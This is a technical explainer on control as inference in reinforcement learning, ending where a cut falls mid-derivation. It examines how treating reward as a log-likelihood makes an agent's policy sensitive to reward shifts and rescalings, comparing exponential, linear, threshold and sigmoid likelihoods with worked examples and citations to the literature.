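# How reading reward as a log-likelihood changes what an agent does when reward is shifted or rescaled

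## Reward, expected utility and the optimality variable

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts over many steps and receives a number, the reward, after each one. The usual aim is to find the way of acting that maximizes the expected total reward. Control as inference approaches the same problem by converting each reward into the probability that the step was "optimal", then computing which actions are likely given that every step was optimal.

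In decision theory, the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The scale of log-probabilities is not arbitrary, because zero always means certainty. When reward is read as a log-probability, a shift or rescaling that looks harmless can therefore change what the agent does. Some of these shifts and rescalings would also change the behavior of an ordinary reward maximizer, while others matter only under the log-probability reading.

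### States, actions and return

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount rate. In a maze, the state is the square the agent occupies and the actions are the available moves. The transition probabilities give the chance of landing on each square after each move, including the chance of slipping. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

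A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Following a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that occurs. The return is the sum of the rewards along one trajectory. Many problems also have a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35 per cent of its undiscounted value.

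Some tasks run for a fixed number of steps or forever. Others come in episodes, which end when, for example, the agent reaches a goal or falls off a ledge. To keep the mathematics uniform, theorists usually let the process continue after an episode ends, in an absorbing state that the agent never leaves. Skalse and colleagues define such terminal states as having zero reward.

### What expected-utility theory leaves free

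Expected-utility theory starts from an agent's preferences between lotteries, such as a 30 per cent chance of one outcome and a 70 per cent chance of another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set four conditions on these preferences. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and its preferences never form a cycle (transitivity). If one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of the outer two is just as good as the middle one (continuity). Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged (independence). Preferences meet all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The only other functions that represent the same preferences in this way are those of the form au + b, with a greater than zero.

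*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives a construction that shows where this freedom comes from. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of an outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a lottery with chance p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. The choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary, as long as the better outcome gets the larger number. If an outcome has a utility of 0.7 on this scale, replacing 1 and 0 with 100 and 50 changes its utility to 85 but leaves every comparison between lotteries the same.

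In a sequential problem, the outcomes in this theorem are whole trajectories, and the return plays the role of utility. But reward arrives at each step, so the analogy with Celsius and Fahrenheit starts to mislead. An offset is a constant added to the reward of every step, whereas a whole-return constant is added once to the return. The theorem guarantees unchanged preferences only for a whole-return constant. Suppose a two-step trajectory has return 3 and a five-step trajectory has return 1. A whole-return constant of 1 changes the returns to 4 and 2, which preserves their order, but an offset of 1 changes them to 5 and 6, which reverses it. This problem arises in plain reward maximization, before any probabilities of optimality are introduced. It disappears if every trajectory has the same number of steps, because the offset then adds the same total to each.

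Two theorems about when a per-step reward can represent preferences support this. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out that the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions already let us define a reward as the change in utility from adding one more step to the history. In general, that reward depends on the entire history. To make it depend only on the latest step, they add a fifth condition, which governs how much a preference between two futures shrinks when the same step precedes both. The resulting reward function is unique up to a positive scale factor. It has no free additive constant because the theorem assigns the empty history a utility of zero, so any offset would change the relative utilities of histories of different lengths. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach the same uniqueness result for undiscounted sums of reward.

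Per-step changes to the reward can also shift every return by the same constant. Potential shaping adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward, where Φ is some function of the state that equals zero at terminal states. Over a complete trajectory the intermediate terms cancel, leaving minus the value of Φ at the starting state. If Φ has the same value k at every possible starting state, every return falls by exactly k. Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences over lotteries of complete trajectories fix the reward up to shaping of this kind, positive scaling, and arbitrary changes to transitions that can never occur. Bowling and colleagues find less freedom because they let preferences range over all finite histories, including fragments that stop midway, and on a fragment the potential at the last state does not cancel.

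### The optimality variable

Levine's 2018 tutorial is the usual reference for the probabilistic construction. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, begins with the chain of states and actions and attaches to each step t an invented yes/no variable O_t, the optimality variable. Its probability of "yes" depends on the reward:

p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t, a_t))

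Reward is thus a log-likelihood. A reward of 0 means that the step is certainly optimal, a reward of −0.1 gives a probability of about 0.90, and a reward of −3 gives about 0.05. The formula as it stands needs rewards of zero or less, because a positive reward would give a probability above one. A common variant divides the reward by a positive number α, the temperature, before exponentiating. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, presents the model in that form and states that the exponential is a modelling assumption, which researchers choose because it makes the answer match a known type of reinforcement learning.

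The next step is to suppose that O_t = 1 at every step from 1 to T and to apply Bayes' rule. The prior probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state, times the probability of each transition, times the probability of each action before anything is known about optimality. This last distribution is the action prior. Levine takes it to be uniform, which costs no generality, since a non-uniform prior can move into the reward as an extra term. The likelihood is the product of the factors exp(r) over the steps, and a product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum. So

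p(trajectory | all steps optimal) ∝ p(trajectory) × exp(return)

When the dynamics are deterministic and the action prior is uniform, every feasible trajectory of T steps from a given start has the same prior probability, so its posterior probability is proportional to the exponential of its return. If there are only two such trajectories, with returns of −1 and −2, their weights are e^−1 and e^−2, or 0.368 and 0.135, which normalize to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

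The policy derived from this posterior is the probability of action a_t given state s_t and given that every step from t onwards is optimal. Earlier steps can be ignored because the state already captures their effect on the future. Levine computes the policy by working backwards from the last step. Let β_t(s, a) be the probability that all steps from t to T are optimal, given that the agent is in state s at time t and takes action a. At the last step, β is exp(r). At earlier steps, it is exp(r) times the average of β_{t+1} over the possible next states and actions. Under a uniform action prior, the policy gives each action a probability proportional to its β.

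Taking logarithms brings the result closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. Write Q(s, a) for log β_t(s, a), leaving the time index out, and define

V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

The value of a state, V(s), is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over its actions. This is a softened version of the maximum Q, which an ordinary method would use as the value. It is close to the maximum when one action has a much larger Q than the rest, and noticeably above it when several are near the top. For Q-values of −1 and −2, V(s) is about −0.69, while the maximum is −1. The policy is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

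### Conditioning on luck, or only on actions

Exact conditioning means computing the true posterior given optimality, as in the derivation above. When the dynamics are random, that posterior covers chance events as well as actions. A transition to a promising state makes later optimality more likely, so, by Bayes' rule, learning that all later steps were optimal raises the probability that the promising transition occurred. The backward recursion becomes

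Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(next state))]

where E is the average over next states under the true transition probabilities. An ordinary recursion would average V itself. Averaging its exponential gives extra weight to the best possible outcomes, which makes the resulting policy risk-seeking. With deterministic dynamics there is only one next state, and the two averages coincide.

Fixed-dynamics inference removes the tilt by restricting what inference may change. The analyst considers only trajectory distributions q that use the true starting distribution, the true transition probabilities and some policy π, and looks for the π that brings q as close as possible to the exact posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under q of log q minus the log of the posterior, which is zero only when the two distributions agree. Because both contain the same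 transition probabilities, those terms cancel:

log q(trajectory) − log p(trajectory | all steps optimal) = Σ_t [log π(a_t | s_t) − r(s_t, a_t)] + constant

Minimizing the average of the left side is therefore the same as maximizing the average of Σ_t [r(s_t, a_t) − log π(a_t | s_t)]. The average of −log π is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are. The objective that comes out is expected return plus an entropy bonus at every step, and this is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Its recursion is

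Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(next state)]

with V and the policy as before. With a temperature α in the likelihood, the objective is expected return plus α times the entropy, and as α approaches zero the solution approaches that of ordinary reward maximization.

The constant in the cancellation absorbs the action prior. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) keeps the prior explicit and takes the logarithm of the average of the exponentials over actions, whereas Levine takes the logarithm of their sum. With A actions and a temperature of one, the two versions of V differ by log A for each remaining step. Both give the same policy as long as the agent's actions do not affect the number of remaining steps.

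### Discounting as a chance of stopping

The derivation so far has no discount factor. Levine adds one by changing the dynamics. At every step, whatever the action, the process moves with probability 1 − γ into an absorbing state with reward zero, and the original transition probabilities are multiplied by γ. The process avoids the absorbing state for t steps with probability γ^t, so a reward t steps from now contributes γ^t times its value to the expected undiscounted sum, as discounting requires. In the recursion for fixed-dynamics inference, E[V(next state)] becomes γE[V(next state)], because the absorbing state has a value of zero. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use the same device in a setting where episodes may already end by chance, where a termination probability of p becomes 1 − γ(1 − p).

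Under the log-likelihood reading, the absorbing state's reward of zero also means that every step after absorption counts as certainly optimal, because zero is the logarithm of one. With exact conditioning, the logarithm also includes the absorbing branch, and the recursion becomes r(s, a) + log(γE[exp(V(next state))] + 1 − γ). Anyone converting a discounted problem should therefore check whether the discount is applied to the transitions or to the rewards. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, multiply the cost (the reward with its sign reversed) at step t by γ^t. This gives the same expected return as using an absorbing state, but in general a different exact posterior, because it shrinks the later log-likelihoods instead of averaging over random stopping times.

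### Where the construction came from

Several lines of work led to this model. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) credits Attias with introducing planning as inference in 2003, and Toussaint and Storkey with extending it in 2006. Dvijotham and Todorov, in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (2012), trace a second line, from control theory, to Fleming and Mitter, who found that an exponential transformation makes the central equation of certain control problems linear. Kappen, working in continuous time, and Todorov, working in discrete time, built on that result independently. In their problems the controller is penalized for pushing the system away from its passive behaviour, and the penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Ziebart (2010) derived entropy-regularized control from the principle of maximum entropy. Toussaint had meanwhile used a binary variable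 with likelihood exp(−η × cost), where η is an inverse temperature, to plan trajectories, and Rawlik and colleagues worked out how that model relates to classical control. They proved that minimizing the divergence over deterministic policies alone, with a uniform action prior, recovers the original control problem. Levine's tutorial then put these strands into one notation. In a more recent variant, *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026), the unknown quantity is the policy itself, with its expected return as the log-density, and individual steps have no optimality variables.

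### Two standards for a harmless change

A change of reward can be harmless by either of two standards. The weaker standard is that the same action ranks first in every state, by expected return for an ordinary maximizer or by probability for an inferred policy. The stricter standard is that every action keeps its exact probability. An ordinary maximizer needs only the weaker standard, because its choice doesn't depend on how far the best action is ahead of the others. An agent that samples its actions from a posterior needs the stricter one, because how often it takes second-best actions does depend on that distance.

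Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which changes of reward preserve optimal behavior and which preserve the maximum-entropy policy in a fixed environment. Optimal behavior is preserved by any change that keeps the same set of best actions in each state, even if it reorders or rescales the others. Only two kinds of change, alone or combined, preserve the maximum-entropy policy at a given temperature: potential shaping, and moving reward among an action's possible next states while keeping the action's expected reward the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the maximum-entropy result as an "if and only if" condition.

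Positive scaling belongs to the first class but generally not to the second. Doubling all rewards in the earlier example changes the returns from −1 and −2 to −2 and −4. An ordinary maximizer still picks the first trajectory, but that trajectory's posterior probability rises from 0.73 to 0.88.

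## Choosing how reward becomes a probability

In that example, doubling the rewards raised the better trajectory's probability because the likelihood was the exponential of the return. Under some other likelihoods, doubling every reward has no effect, but adding a constant does. Converting rewards to probabilities therefore starts with choosing a function, most commonly the exponential.

### Ortega and Braun's axioms

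The most ambitious defence of the exponential derives it from axioms. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, describe an agent by a probability distribution over events and ask what a utility function for that agent must look like. They set three conditions. Utilities are real numbers. One event has a higher utility than another exactly when it is more probable. And utilities add, up to a constant β:

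U(A and B) = U(A) + U(B given A) − β

In their example, the utility of a coffee and a croissant is the utility of the coffee, plus the utility of the croissant for someone who already has the coffee, minus a constant β. They include it because only differences between utilities should matter.

Probabilities multiply where utilities add, which already points to the logarithm. To see why no other function will do, write utility as f(p), some function of probability, and take n events in a row that each have probability p given the earlier ones. Their joint probability is pⁿ, so additivity requires

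f(pⁿ) − β = n(f(p) − β)

Three heads in a row must therefore lie three times as far below β as a single head. This settles f along the powers of one number. To compare two unrelated probabilities p and q, the proof takes a large n and finds the neighbouring powers q^m and q^(m+1) that enclose pⁿ. Taking logarithms places log p / log q between m/n and (m+1)/n. Because more probable events have higher utility, (f(p) − β)/(f(q) − β) lies between the same two fractions. The gap shrinks to nothing as n grows, so the two ratios are equal, and

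f(p) = α log p + β, with α > 0

The theorem leaves both α and β free. Since log 1 is zero, β is the utility of an event that is certain to happen. Solving for the probability gives exp((U − β)/α), so α is the temperature. Adding a constant to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged, because β rises by the same amount. Multiplying every utility by a factor leaves them unchanged only if α is multiplied by that factor too, so doubling the utilities while α stays fixed describes a different agent.

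Two companion papers remove the constant β. *A conversion between utility and information* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) does so by requiring strict additivity, which gives the certain event a reward of zero and no event a positive reward. Levine's likelihood puts the same upper limit on reward. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) removes β by stating the conditions for differences in utility. It also allows a negative α, for an opponent who makes the most desirable outcomes the least likely.

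The theorem depends most on the condition that links probability to desirability, which expected-utility theory does not include. A maximizer always picks the better action, so how often it picks an action doesn't show how much better that action is. Ortega and Braun defend the link by explaining behavior through its purpose, so that one event is more probable than another because it is more desirable. This explanation suits actions the agent selects much better than events it only predicts, since rain can be likely without being desirable. A sceptic can accept the theorem and still deny that it applies to a given agent.

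Ortega and Braun also reach the exponential by a route that avoids this objection. Suppose an agent has a default distribution P₀ over actions and pays a cost of α for each unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. Maximizing expected utility minus this cost gives

P(a) ∝ P₀(a) exp(U(a)/α)

which is what fixed-dynamics inference gives for a single step, with P₀ as the action prior. Their 2011 paper motivates the cost from thermodynamics: confining a gas particle to a fraction p of its box takes work proportional to −log p, and a decision narrows a distribution in a similar way. If α is a real cost of deliberation, sensitivity to scale is no defect. An agent should choose more carefully when the stakes double and deliberation costs the same as before. Merely changing the units in which both are measured would double α as well, and the behavior would stay the same.

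### Utility as description length

The researcher John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, starts from a utility function and constructs the probabilities. The post describes optimization as pushing the world into states that a particular code can describe briefly. The ideal code for a probabilistic model M gives state x a description of length −log P(x | M), so states that are likely under M have short descriptions. Since the scale and zero of utility are free, any utility function u over finitely many states can be turned into such a model:

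log P(x | M) = αu(x) + β, where β = −log Σ exp(αu(x))

This value of β makes the probabilities sum to one, and every positive α gives a different model. Ortega and Braun had proposed the same conversion in 2009. With infinitely many states the sum may be infinite, and commenters under the post disagreed about how to handle utilities with no upper bound.

If two states have utilities 1 and 2, then with α = 1 their probabilities under M are 0.27 and 0.73, and their descriptions take 1.90 and 0.45 bits. With α = 2 the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88, and the descriptions take 3.07 and 0.18 bits. In both cases, the more likely an action is to bring about the better state, the shorter the expected description. Minimizing expected description length is the same as maximizing expected utility, whatever α is.

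Reading utility as a log-probability is therefore harmless in itself, but it causes problems when an agent has to match a distribution instead of maximizing an expectation. In the post's decomposition, the expected description length equals the entropy of the outcomes plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of their distribution from M. An agent that can produce any distribution over the two states minimizes this sum by bringing about the better state every time. If it minimized only the divergence, it would copy M and bring about the better state 73 per cent of the time with α = 1 and 88 per cent with α = 2. The answer from fixed-dynamics inference depends on the scale because this method minimizes a divergence. The two objectives agree only where the agent cannot change the entropy of the outcomes.

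A commenter, localdeity, objected that compression can be a poor measure of how much an agent gains. If the world has 2^100 possible states and someone dislikes a random quarter of them, picking out one of the liked states takes 99.58 bits instead of 100. That saving is tiny, however strong the dislike. johnswentworth replied that utility differences have no absolute size, whereas bits do. But the post's own formula weakens this reply, because the number of bits depends on α, which the preferences do not determine. If the disliked states have utility 0 and the liked ones utility 1, moving from a disliked state to a liked one shortens the description by 1.44α bits.

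Active inference, a framework from theoretical neuroscience, also normalizes preferences into a probability distribution over outcomes. In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) argue that the two frameworks differ mainly in how they encode preferences. Control as inference adds an optimality variable and leaves the model of the world unchanged, while active inference writes preferences into the model as a prior over observations. According to mattmacdermott, another commenter on Wentworth's post, the framework's founder Karl Friston often builds this prior by exponentiating a utility function and normalizing the result.

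Normalization cancels any constant added to the utility of every observation. It also fixes the zero point. With discrete observations, any observation that is not certain has a negative log-probability, so each extra step lowers the total log-probability even if all the original rewards were positive. Multiplying the utilities by a factor still matters, because the active-inference objective also contains a term for information gained about hidden states. Doubling the utilities gives the preferences more weight relative to that term.

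### The exponential as a convenience

Other researchers treat the probabilistic machinery only as a tool. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, which does without optimality variables, calls them "fictitious". Sampling from a posterior requires a density only up to a constant factor, so nothing in the model has to be the probability of a "yes". *Approximate Inference for Stochastic Planning in Factored Spaces* (2022) notes several existing ways to replace real-valued rewards with binary variables, and chooses among them for speed. A single variable for the total reward would depend on every time step and make inference slow, so the paper spreads the total over a chain of binary variables that each depend on only a few others.

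Removing the optimality variables does not remove the exponential from *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, however, where expected return is still a log-density. And when a model does multiply a likelihood over the steps, there is a reason for the exponential that owes nothing to convenience. Let g be an increasing function that turns each step's reward into a likelihood. Suppose that any two trajectories with the same number of steps and the same return must get the same total likelihood. Then the argument Ortega and Braun used for utility applies to g, and the only possibility is

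g(r) = c exp(r/α)

for positive constants c and α. Other functions favor some ways of distributing the same return. Rewards of −1 and −1 have the same sum as rewards of 0 and −2, and under the exponential with c and α equal to one both pairs have a likelihood of 0.135. Under the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−r)), the even pair has a likelihood of 0.072 and the uneven pair 0.060. The constant c is an offset in another form, since it contributes one factor for every step.

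The exponential is thus the right function when the per-step likelihoods are multiplied together and their product should depend only on the return. A modeller who attaches a single optimality variable to the whole trajectory, or to one randomly chosen step, can use another function.

### Four likelihoods for one decision

The differences are easiest to see when an agent makes a single decision between action 1, worth u₁, and action 2, worth u₂, with both outcomes certain. If the action prior is uniform, Bayes' rule gives the odds of action 1 against action 2 as the ratio of their likelihoods. Because there is only one step, adding a constant to each step's reward is the same as adding it to the whole return.

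Under the exponential likelihood with a temperature of one, the odds of option 1 over option 2 are exp(u₁ − u₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the options' values. Adding a constant to both values leaves the odds unchanged. Multiplying both values by k raises the odds to the power k.

A linear likelihood uses the reward itself as the probability, after the analyst maps it into the range from 0 to 1. Toussaint and Storkey (2006) use it for sequential problems in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*. Their model draws a random length T with probability (1 − γ)γ^T, runs the process for that long, and produces one yes/no reward at the end. The probability of "yes" is exactly (1 − γ) times the expected discounted return, so maximizing the likelihood also maximizes expected return. For the single decision, the odds are u₁/u₂. Multiplying both rewards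 by a positive factor leaves these odds unchanged, but adding a constant to both changes them. Neither changes which action ranks first.

The linear likelihood is closely related to target-based utility in decision theory. Abbas, in *An Information Theory For Preferences*, points out that a utility function running from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best has the mathematical properties of a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a random quantity is at most x. The utility of x can therefore be read as the probability that x meets an uncertain target. If the target is equally likely to lie anywhere between the worst and best outcomes, utility is linear in x.

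If the target is a known number R*, utility is a step function, equal to 0 below R* and 1 at or above it. Abbas connects this shape with Herbert Simon's suggestion that people simplify decisions by classifying outcomes as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Used as a likelihood, the step function makes a trajectory optimal exactly when its return is at least R*. Applying the same strictly increasing transformation to the return and R* leaves the result unchanged.

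The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and accepts rewards of any size. The odds of choosing an action with reward u₁ over one with reward u₂ are (1 + exp(−u₂))/(1 + exp(−u₁)), so adding a constant to both rewards or multiplying both by a factor generally changes the odds. For large negative rewards the sigmoid behaves almost like the exponential, and for large positive ones the odds are close to 1.

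The table gives the odds for values of 2 and 1, for those values with 10 added to each, and for the original values doubled. The threshold is 1.5 in the first case, 11.5 in the second, and 3 in the third.

| Likelihood | Odds of action 1 | Values 2 and 1 | Values 12 and 11 | Values 4 and 2 | What cancels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(u₁ − u₂) | 2.72 | 2.72 | 7.39 | A constant |
| Linear, with a fixed zero | u₁/u₂ | 2.00 | 1.09 | 2.00 | A positive factor |
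| Threshold, moved with the values | Equal if both pass; all or nothing if one passes | Action 1 only | Action 1 only | Action 1 only | Any increasing transformation |
| Sigmoid | (1 + exp(−u₂))/(1 + exp(−u₁)) | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.11 | Neither |

All four likelihoods fit the target interpretation. The sigmoid corresponds to a target with a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. The exponential corresponds to a target that is never above zero, with lower values steadily less likely. Changing the reward is harmless if the target's distribution changes with it. The table's rows differ because an analyst who rescales the rewards usually leaves the likelihood function, and hence the target, unchanged.

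Some versions of the linear likelihood adjust automatically when reward is shifted or rescaled. *Forward and Backward Bellman equations improve the efficiency of EM algorithm* (2021), which concerns planning by several agents with incomplete information, computes the probability of "optimal" from the minimum and maximum of the reward function. Recomputing these after each change cancels any added constant or positive factor. However, the odds between two actions then depend on outcomes that may be irrelevant to the decision. If the lowest possible reward is 0, actions worth 2 and 1 have odds of 2 to 1. Adding a state with a reward of −10 changes those odds to 12 to 11.

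A likelihood can also fail to preserve preferences even if transforming the reward doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Suppose the threshold is 10, and an agent can have either 9 for certain or a 5 per cent chance of 10 and otherwise nothing. The threshold likelihood puts all the probability on the gamble, although the expected values are 9 for the certain option and 0.5 for the gamble. Of the four likelihoods, only the linear one ranks gambles by expected reward without fixed-dynamics inference. This is because the probability that a risky action is "optimal" is the average of the likelihood over its outcomes, and the average of a linear function depends only on the expected reward.

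### Reweighting by reward, round after round

With rewards of 2 and 1, one round of the linear likelihood makes the agent take the better action only twice as often as the worse one. Methods built on this likelihood therefore repeat the calculation, using each round's posterior as the next round's action prior. After n rounds, the odds are (u₁/u₂)ⁿ. In this example they pass 99 to 1 in 7 rounds, because 2⁷ is 128. If 10 is added to both rewards, each round multiplies the odds by only 12/11, and reaching 99 to 1 takes 53 rounds. The agent ends up with the same policy, but if stopped after 7 rounds it would still take the worse action about 35 per cent of the time. With the exponential likelihood, reaching 99 to 1 takes 5 rounds in both cases.

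This loop is the core of reward-weighted policy search, a family of learning methods. These methods use expectation-maximization, a procedure for fitting models with unobserved variables. One step infers which actions probably led to reward under the current policy, and the other fits a new policy to those actions. Dayan and Hinton brought the procedure to reinforcement learning in 1997. *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-Weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) adapted it to robot control problems with immediate reward. Kober and Peters later extended it to whole episodes of movement.

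Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, write the exact update as

new π(a | s) = π(a | s) Q(s, a)/V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the average of Q over that policy's actions. Both are ordinary expected returns, without the softened maximum used in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Every reward must be positive, or the new "probabilities" could be negative. Repeated updates provably converge to an optimal policy if the initial policy gives every action nonzero probability and the agent can represent every policy and value exactly. For finite problems, the proven bound on convergence speed depends on the largest ratio, over all states, of a suboptimal action's value to the optimal value. The guarantee weakens as that ratio approaches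 one.

An offset moves the ratio closer to one, and discounting enlarges the effect. Suppose an agent chooses between rewards of 2 and 1 at every step, forever, with γ = 0.9. Always taking the 2 is worth 20, and taking the 1 once before switching to the 2 is worth 19. Near the optimum, each round therefore improves the odds by about 5 per cent. Adding 10 to every reward changes the two values to 120 and 119, and each round then improves the odds by less than 1 per cent. Štrupl and colleagues tested the update in a maze of four rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0.001 for every other step. The 0.001 keeps the rewards positive and barely moves the ratios towards one.

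*Efficient Inference in Markov Control Problems* (2012) assumes non-negative rewards "without loss of generality". This is correct for the optimal policy in a discounted problem that never ends, since an offset adds the same amount to the value of every policy. But the offset also changes the reward-weighted distribution over trajectories and can increase the number of rounds needed. Toussaint and Storkey avoid this slowdown in their experiments by replacing the proportional update with a greedy one, which gives all the probability to the action with the highest value. With exact calculations this is policy iteration, a standard method of ordinary reward maximization, and adding a constant to the reward does not affect it in a problem that never ends.

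Making rewards positive with a curved function is riskier than adding a constant. Peters and Schaal claimed that a class of increasing, positive transformations would leave the optimal solution unchanged, but Štrupl and colleagues show that this is false in general. The claim holds for a single decision with guaranteed rewards, because an increasing function preserves their order, but it can fail when rewards are uncertain. For example, a guaranteed reward of 1 is better than an equal chance of 0 or 1.9, which averages 0.95. After exponentiation, the guaranteed reward becomes 2.72 and the gamble averages 3.84, so the optimal choice changes. Štrupl and colleagues therefore allow only linear transformations, which require knowing a lower bound on the reward in advance.

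### Why a model of exploration used a sigmoid

A recent model of exploration gives a practical reason to reject the exponential. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms. Each arm has an underlying reward level that drifts over time, and the agent sees only noisy payoffs from the arm it picks. Drift and noise both make the agent less certain, but drift gives it something new to learn, while noise makes each observation less informative. Piray proves that the best exploration bonus for a single arm never falls as drift increases and never rises as noise increases.

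Piray then uses control as inference to derive a formula for the bonus. The agent conditions on all future rewards being optimal, and scores each arm by the resulting estimate of its reward level. This is exact conditioning, so the estimate tilts upwards, and the tilt serves as the bonus. With the exponential likelihood, the noise drops out. Averaging exp(r) over Gaussian noise with variance s around a level x gives exp(x) × exp(s/2). The second factor is the same for every x, so normalization removes it, just as it removes a constant added to every reward. The score becomes

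m + Σ/(1 − γ)

where m is the current estimate of the arm's reward level and Σ is the variance of the agent's prediction of it. Noise and drift affect the bonus only through that variance, so the formula cannot tell which of them caused the uncertainty.

The exponential version performed badly in simulations with four arms, 200 steps and γ = 0.95. Piray measured regret, the discounted reward lost compared with always picking the best arm, and averaged it over 1,000 runs. When the arms differed in both drift and noise, regret was 164 for the exponential version, 59 for a policy that never explores and 39 for the sigmoid version. In the same order, regret was 197, 85 and 74 when the arms differed mainly in noise, and 551, 323 and 103 when they differed mainly in drift.

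Part of this failure comes from the scale rather than the shape of the likelihood. Piray used a temperature of one, which at γ = 0.95 makes the bonus 20 times the variance. A temperature of α would divide the bonus by α, and a very high temperature would reproduce the policy that never explores. Tuning the temperature could therefore have removed the worst of the over-exploration, but the bonus would not separate noise from drift at any temperature.

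The sigmoid does separate them, because averaging it over noise flattens the curve, and a flatter curve gives a smaller bonus. But unlike with the exponential, adding a constant to every reward changes the bonus. In the formula that Piray first derives, the bonus shrinks as the estimated reward grows, so adding a large constant would nearly eliminate exploration. In the optimal score for a single arm, adding a constant to the arm's rewards raises the score by that constant and doesn't change the bonus. Piray therefore replaces the factor that depends on the estimate with one half, its average value if estimates are spread symmetrically around zero. The final formula keeps the sigmoid's sensitivity to noise, but its invariance to constants comes from this replacement rather than from the sigmoid.

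## Keeping the likelihood at or below one

Unlike the sigmoid, the exponential gives a valid probability only for rewards of zero or less. A reward of 0.5 would give "optimal" a probability of exp(0.5), or about 1.65. "Not optimal" would then get −0.65, because the two probabilities must sum to one. Most reward functions give some positive rewards, so anyone who uses the exponential likelihood has to deal with those first.

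### Subtracting the maximum

The usual remedy, which Levine gives in a footnote, is to subtract the maximum reward from every reward, provided the reward has an upper bound. Rewards of 3, 1 and −2 become 0, −2 and −5, with likelihoods of 1, 0.135 and 0.007. If all trajectories have the same number of steps, the constant cancels, so subtracting 10 instead of 3 would work just as well. Treating the best possible step as "certainly optimal" is therefore only a convention.

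Later papers usually cover this step in a sentence. Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, write that bounded rewards can be "scaled and centered" until none exceeds zero. Only the centering is needed, because multiplying by a positive factor never changes a reward's sign. Scaling also changes the temperature. Rawat adds that the shift leaves the optimal policy unchanged, which is safe to assume only when the agent cannot affect the number of steps. The next section covers cases where it can.

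A constant much larger than necessary can also cause numerical underflow. In standard double-precision arithmetic, exp(x) rounds to zero once x falls below about −745. If a program multiplies likelihoods over a long trajectory instead of adding their logarithms, such a constant can reduce every trajectory's weight to zero.

### Using a weight instead of a probability

The second remedy is to stop treating exp(r) as a probability. The posterior depends only on the case where every step is optimal, so the value assigned to "not optimal" doesn't affect it. Levine therefore allows an unnormalized factor, a non-negative weight that equals exp(r) for "optimal" and zero for "not optimal". Dividing each trajectory's weight by the sum of all the weights, known as the partition function, gives probabilities. Two trajectories that are equally likely before conditioning on optimality, with returns of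 3 and 2, get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, just as those with returns of −1 and −2 did.

Once only weights matter, we can also drop the optimality variables. This leaves a conditional random field, a standard machine learning model that scores whole sequences and normalizes once over all of them. Levine credits this formulation to Ziebart. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) had earlier used a globally normalized model of this kind to recover a reward function from demonstrated behavior. Allowing positive rewards is particularly useful there, because the learner doesn't know the rewards or their maximum in advance.

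Levine points out that both formulations lead to the same inference. This holds as long as the method never uses the probability of "not optimal" and the partition function is finite.

### When the maximum is unknown

Some learning methods break the first condition. Kobayashi (2021), in *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization*, attaches a single optimality variable to the agent's whole future:

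p(O = 1 | s) = exp((V(s) − C)/τ)

p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp((Q(s, a) − C)/τ)

Here V and Q are ordinary expected discounted returns, τ is the temperature, and C is a constant large enough to keep both probabilities below one. Call the two probabilities p_V and p_Q. The agent learns V by bringing p_V closer to p_Q. It also moves its policy towards the one inferred from "optimal" and away from the one inferred from "not optimal". Because 1 − p_V and 1 − p_Q both enter the calculation, C no longer cancels. The update to V is proportional to

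(Q − V) + τ log((1 − p_V)/(1 − p_Q))

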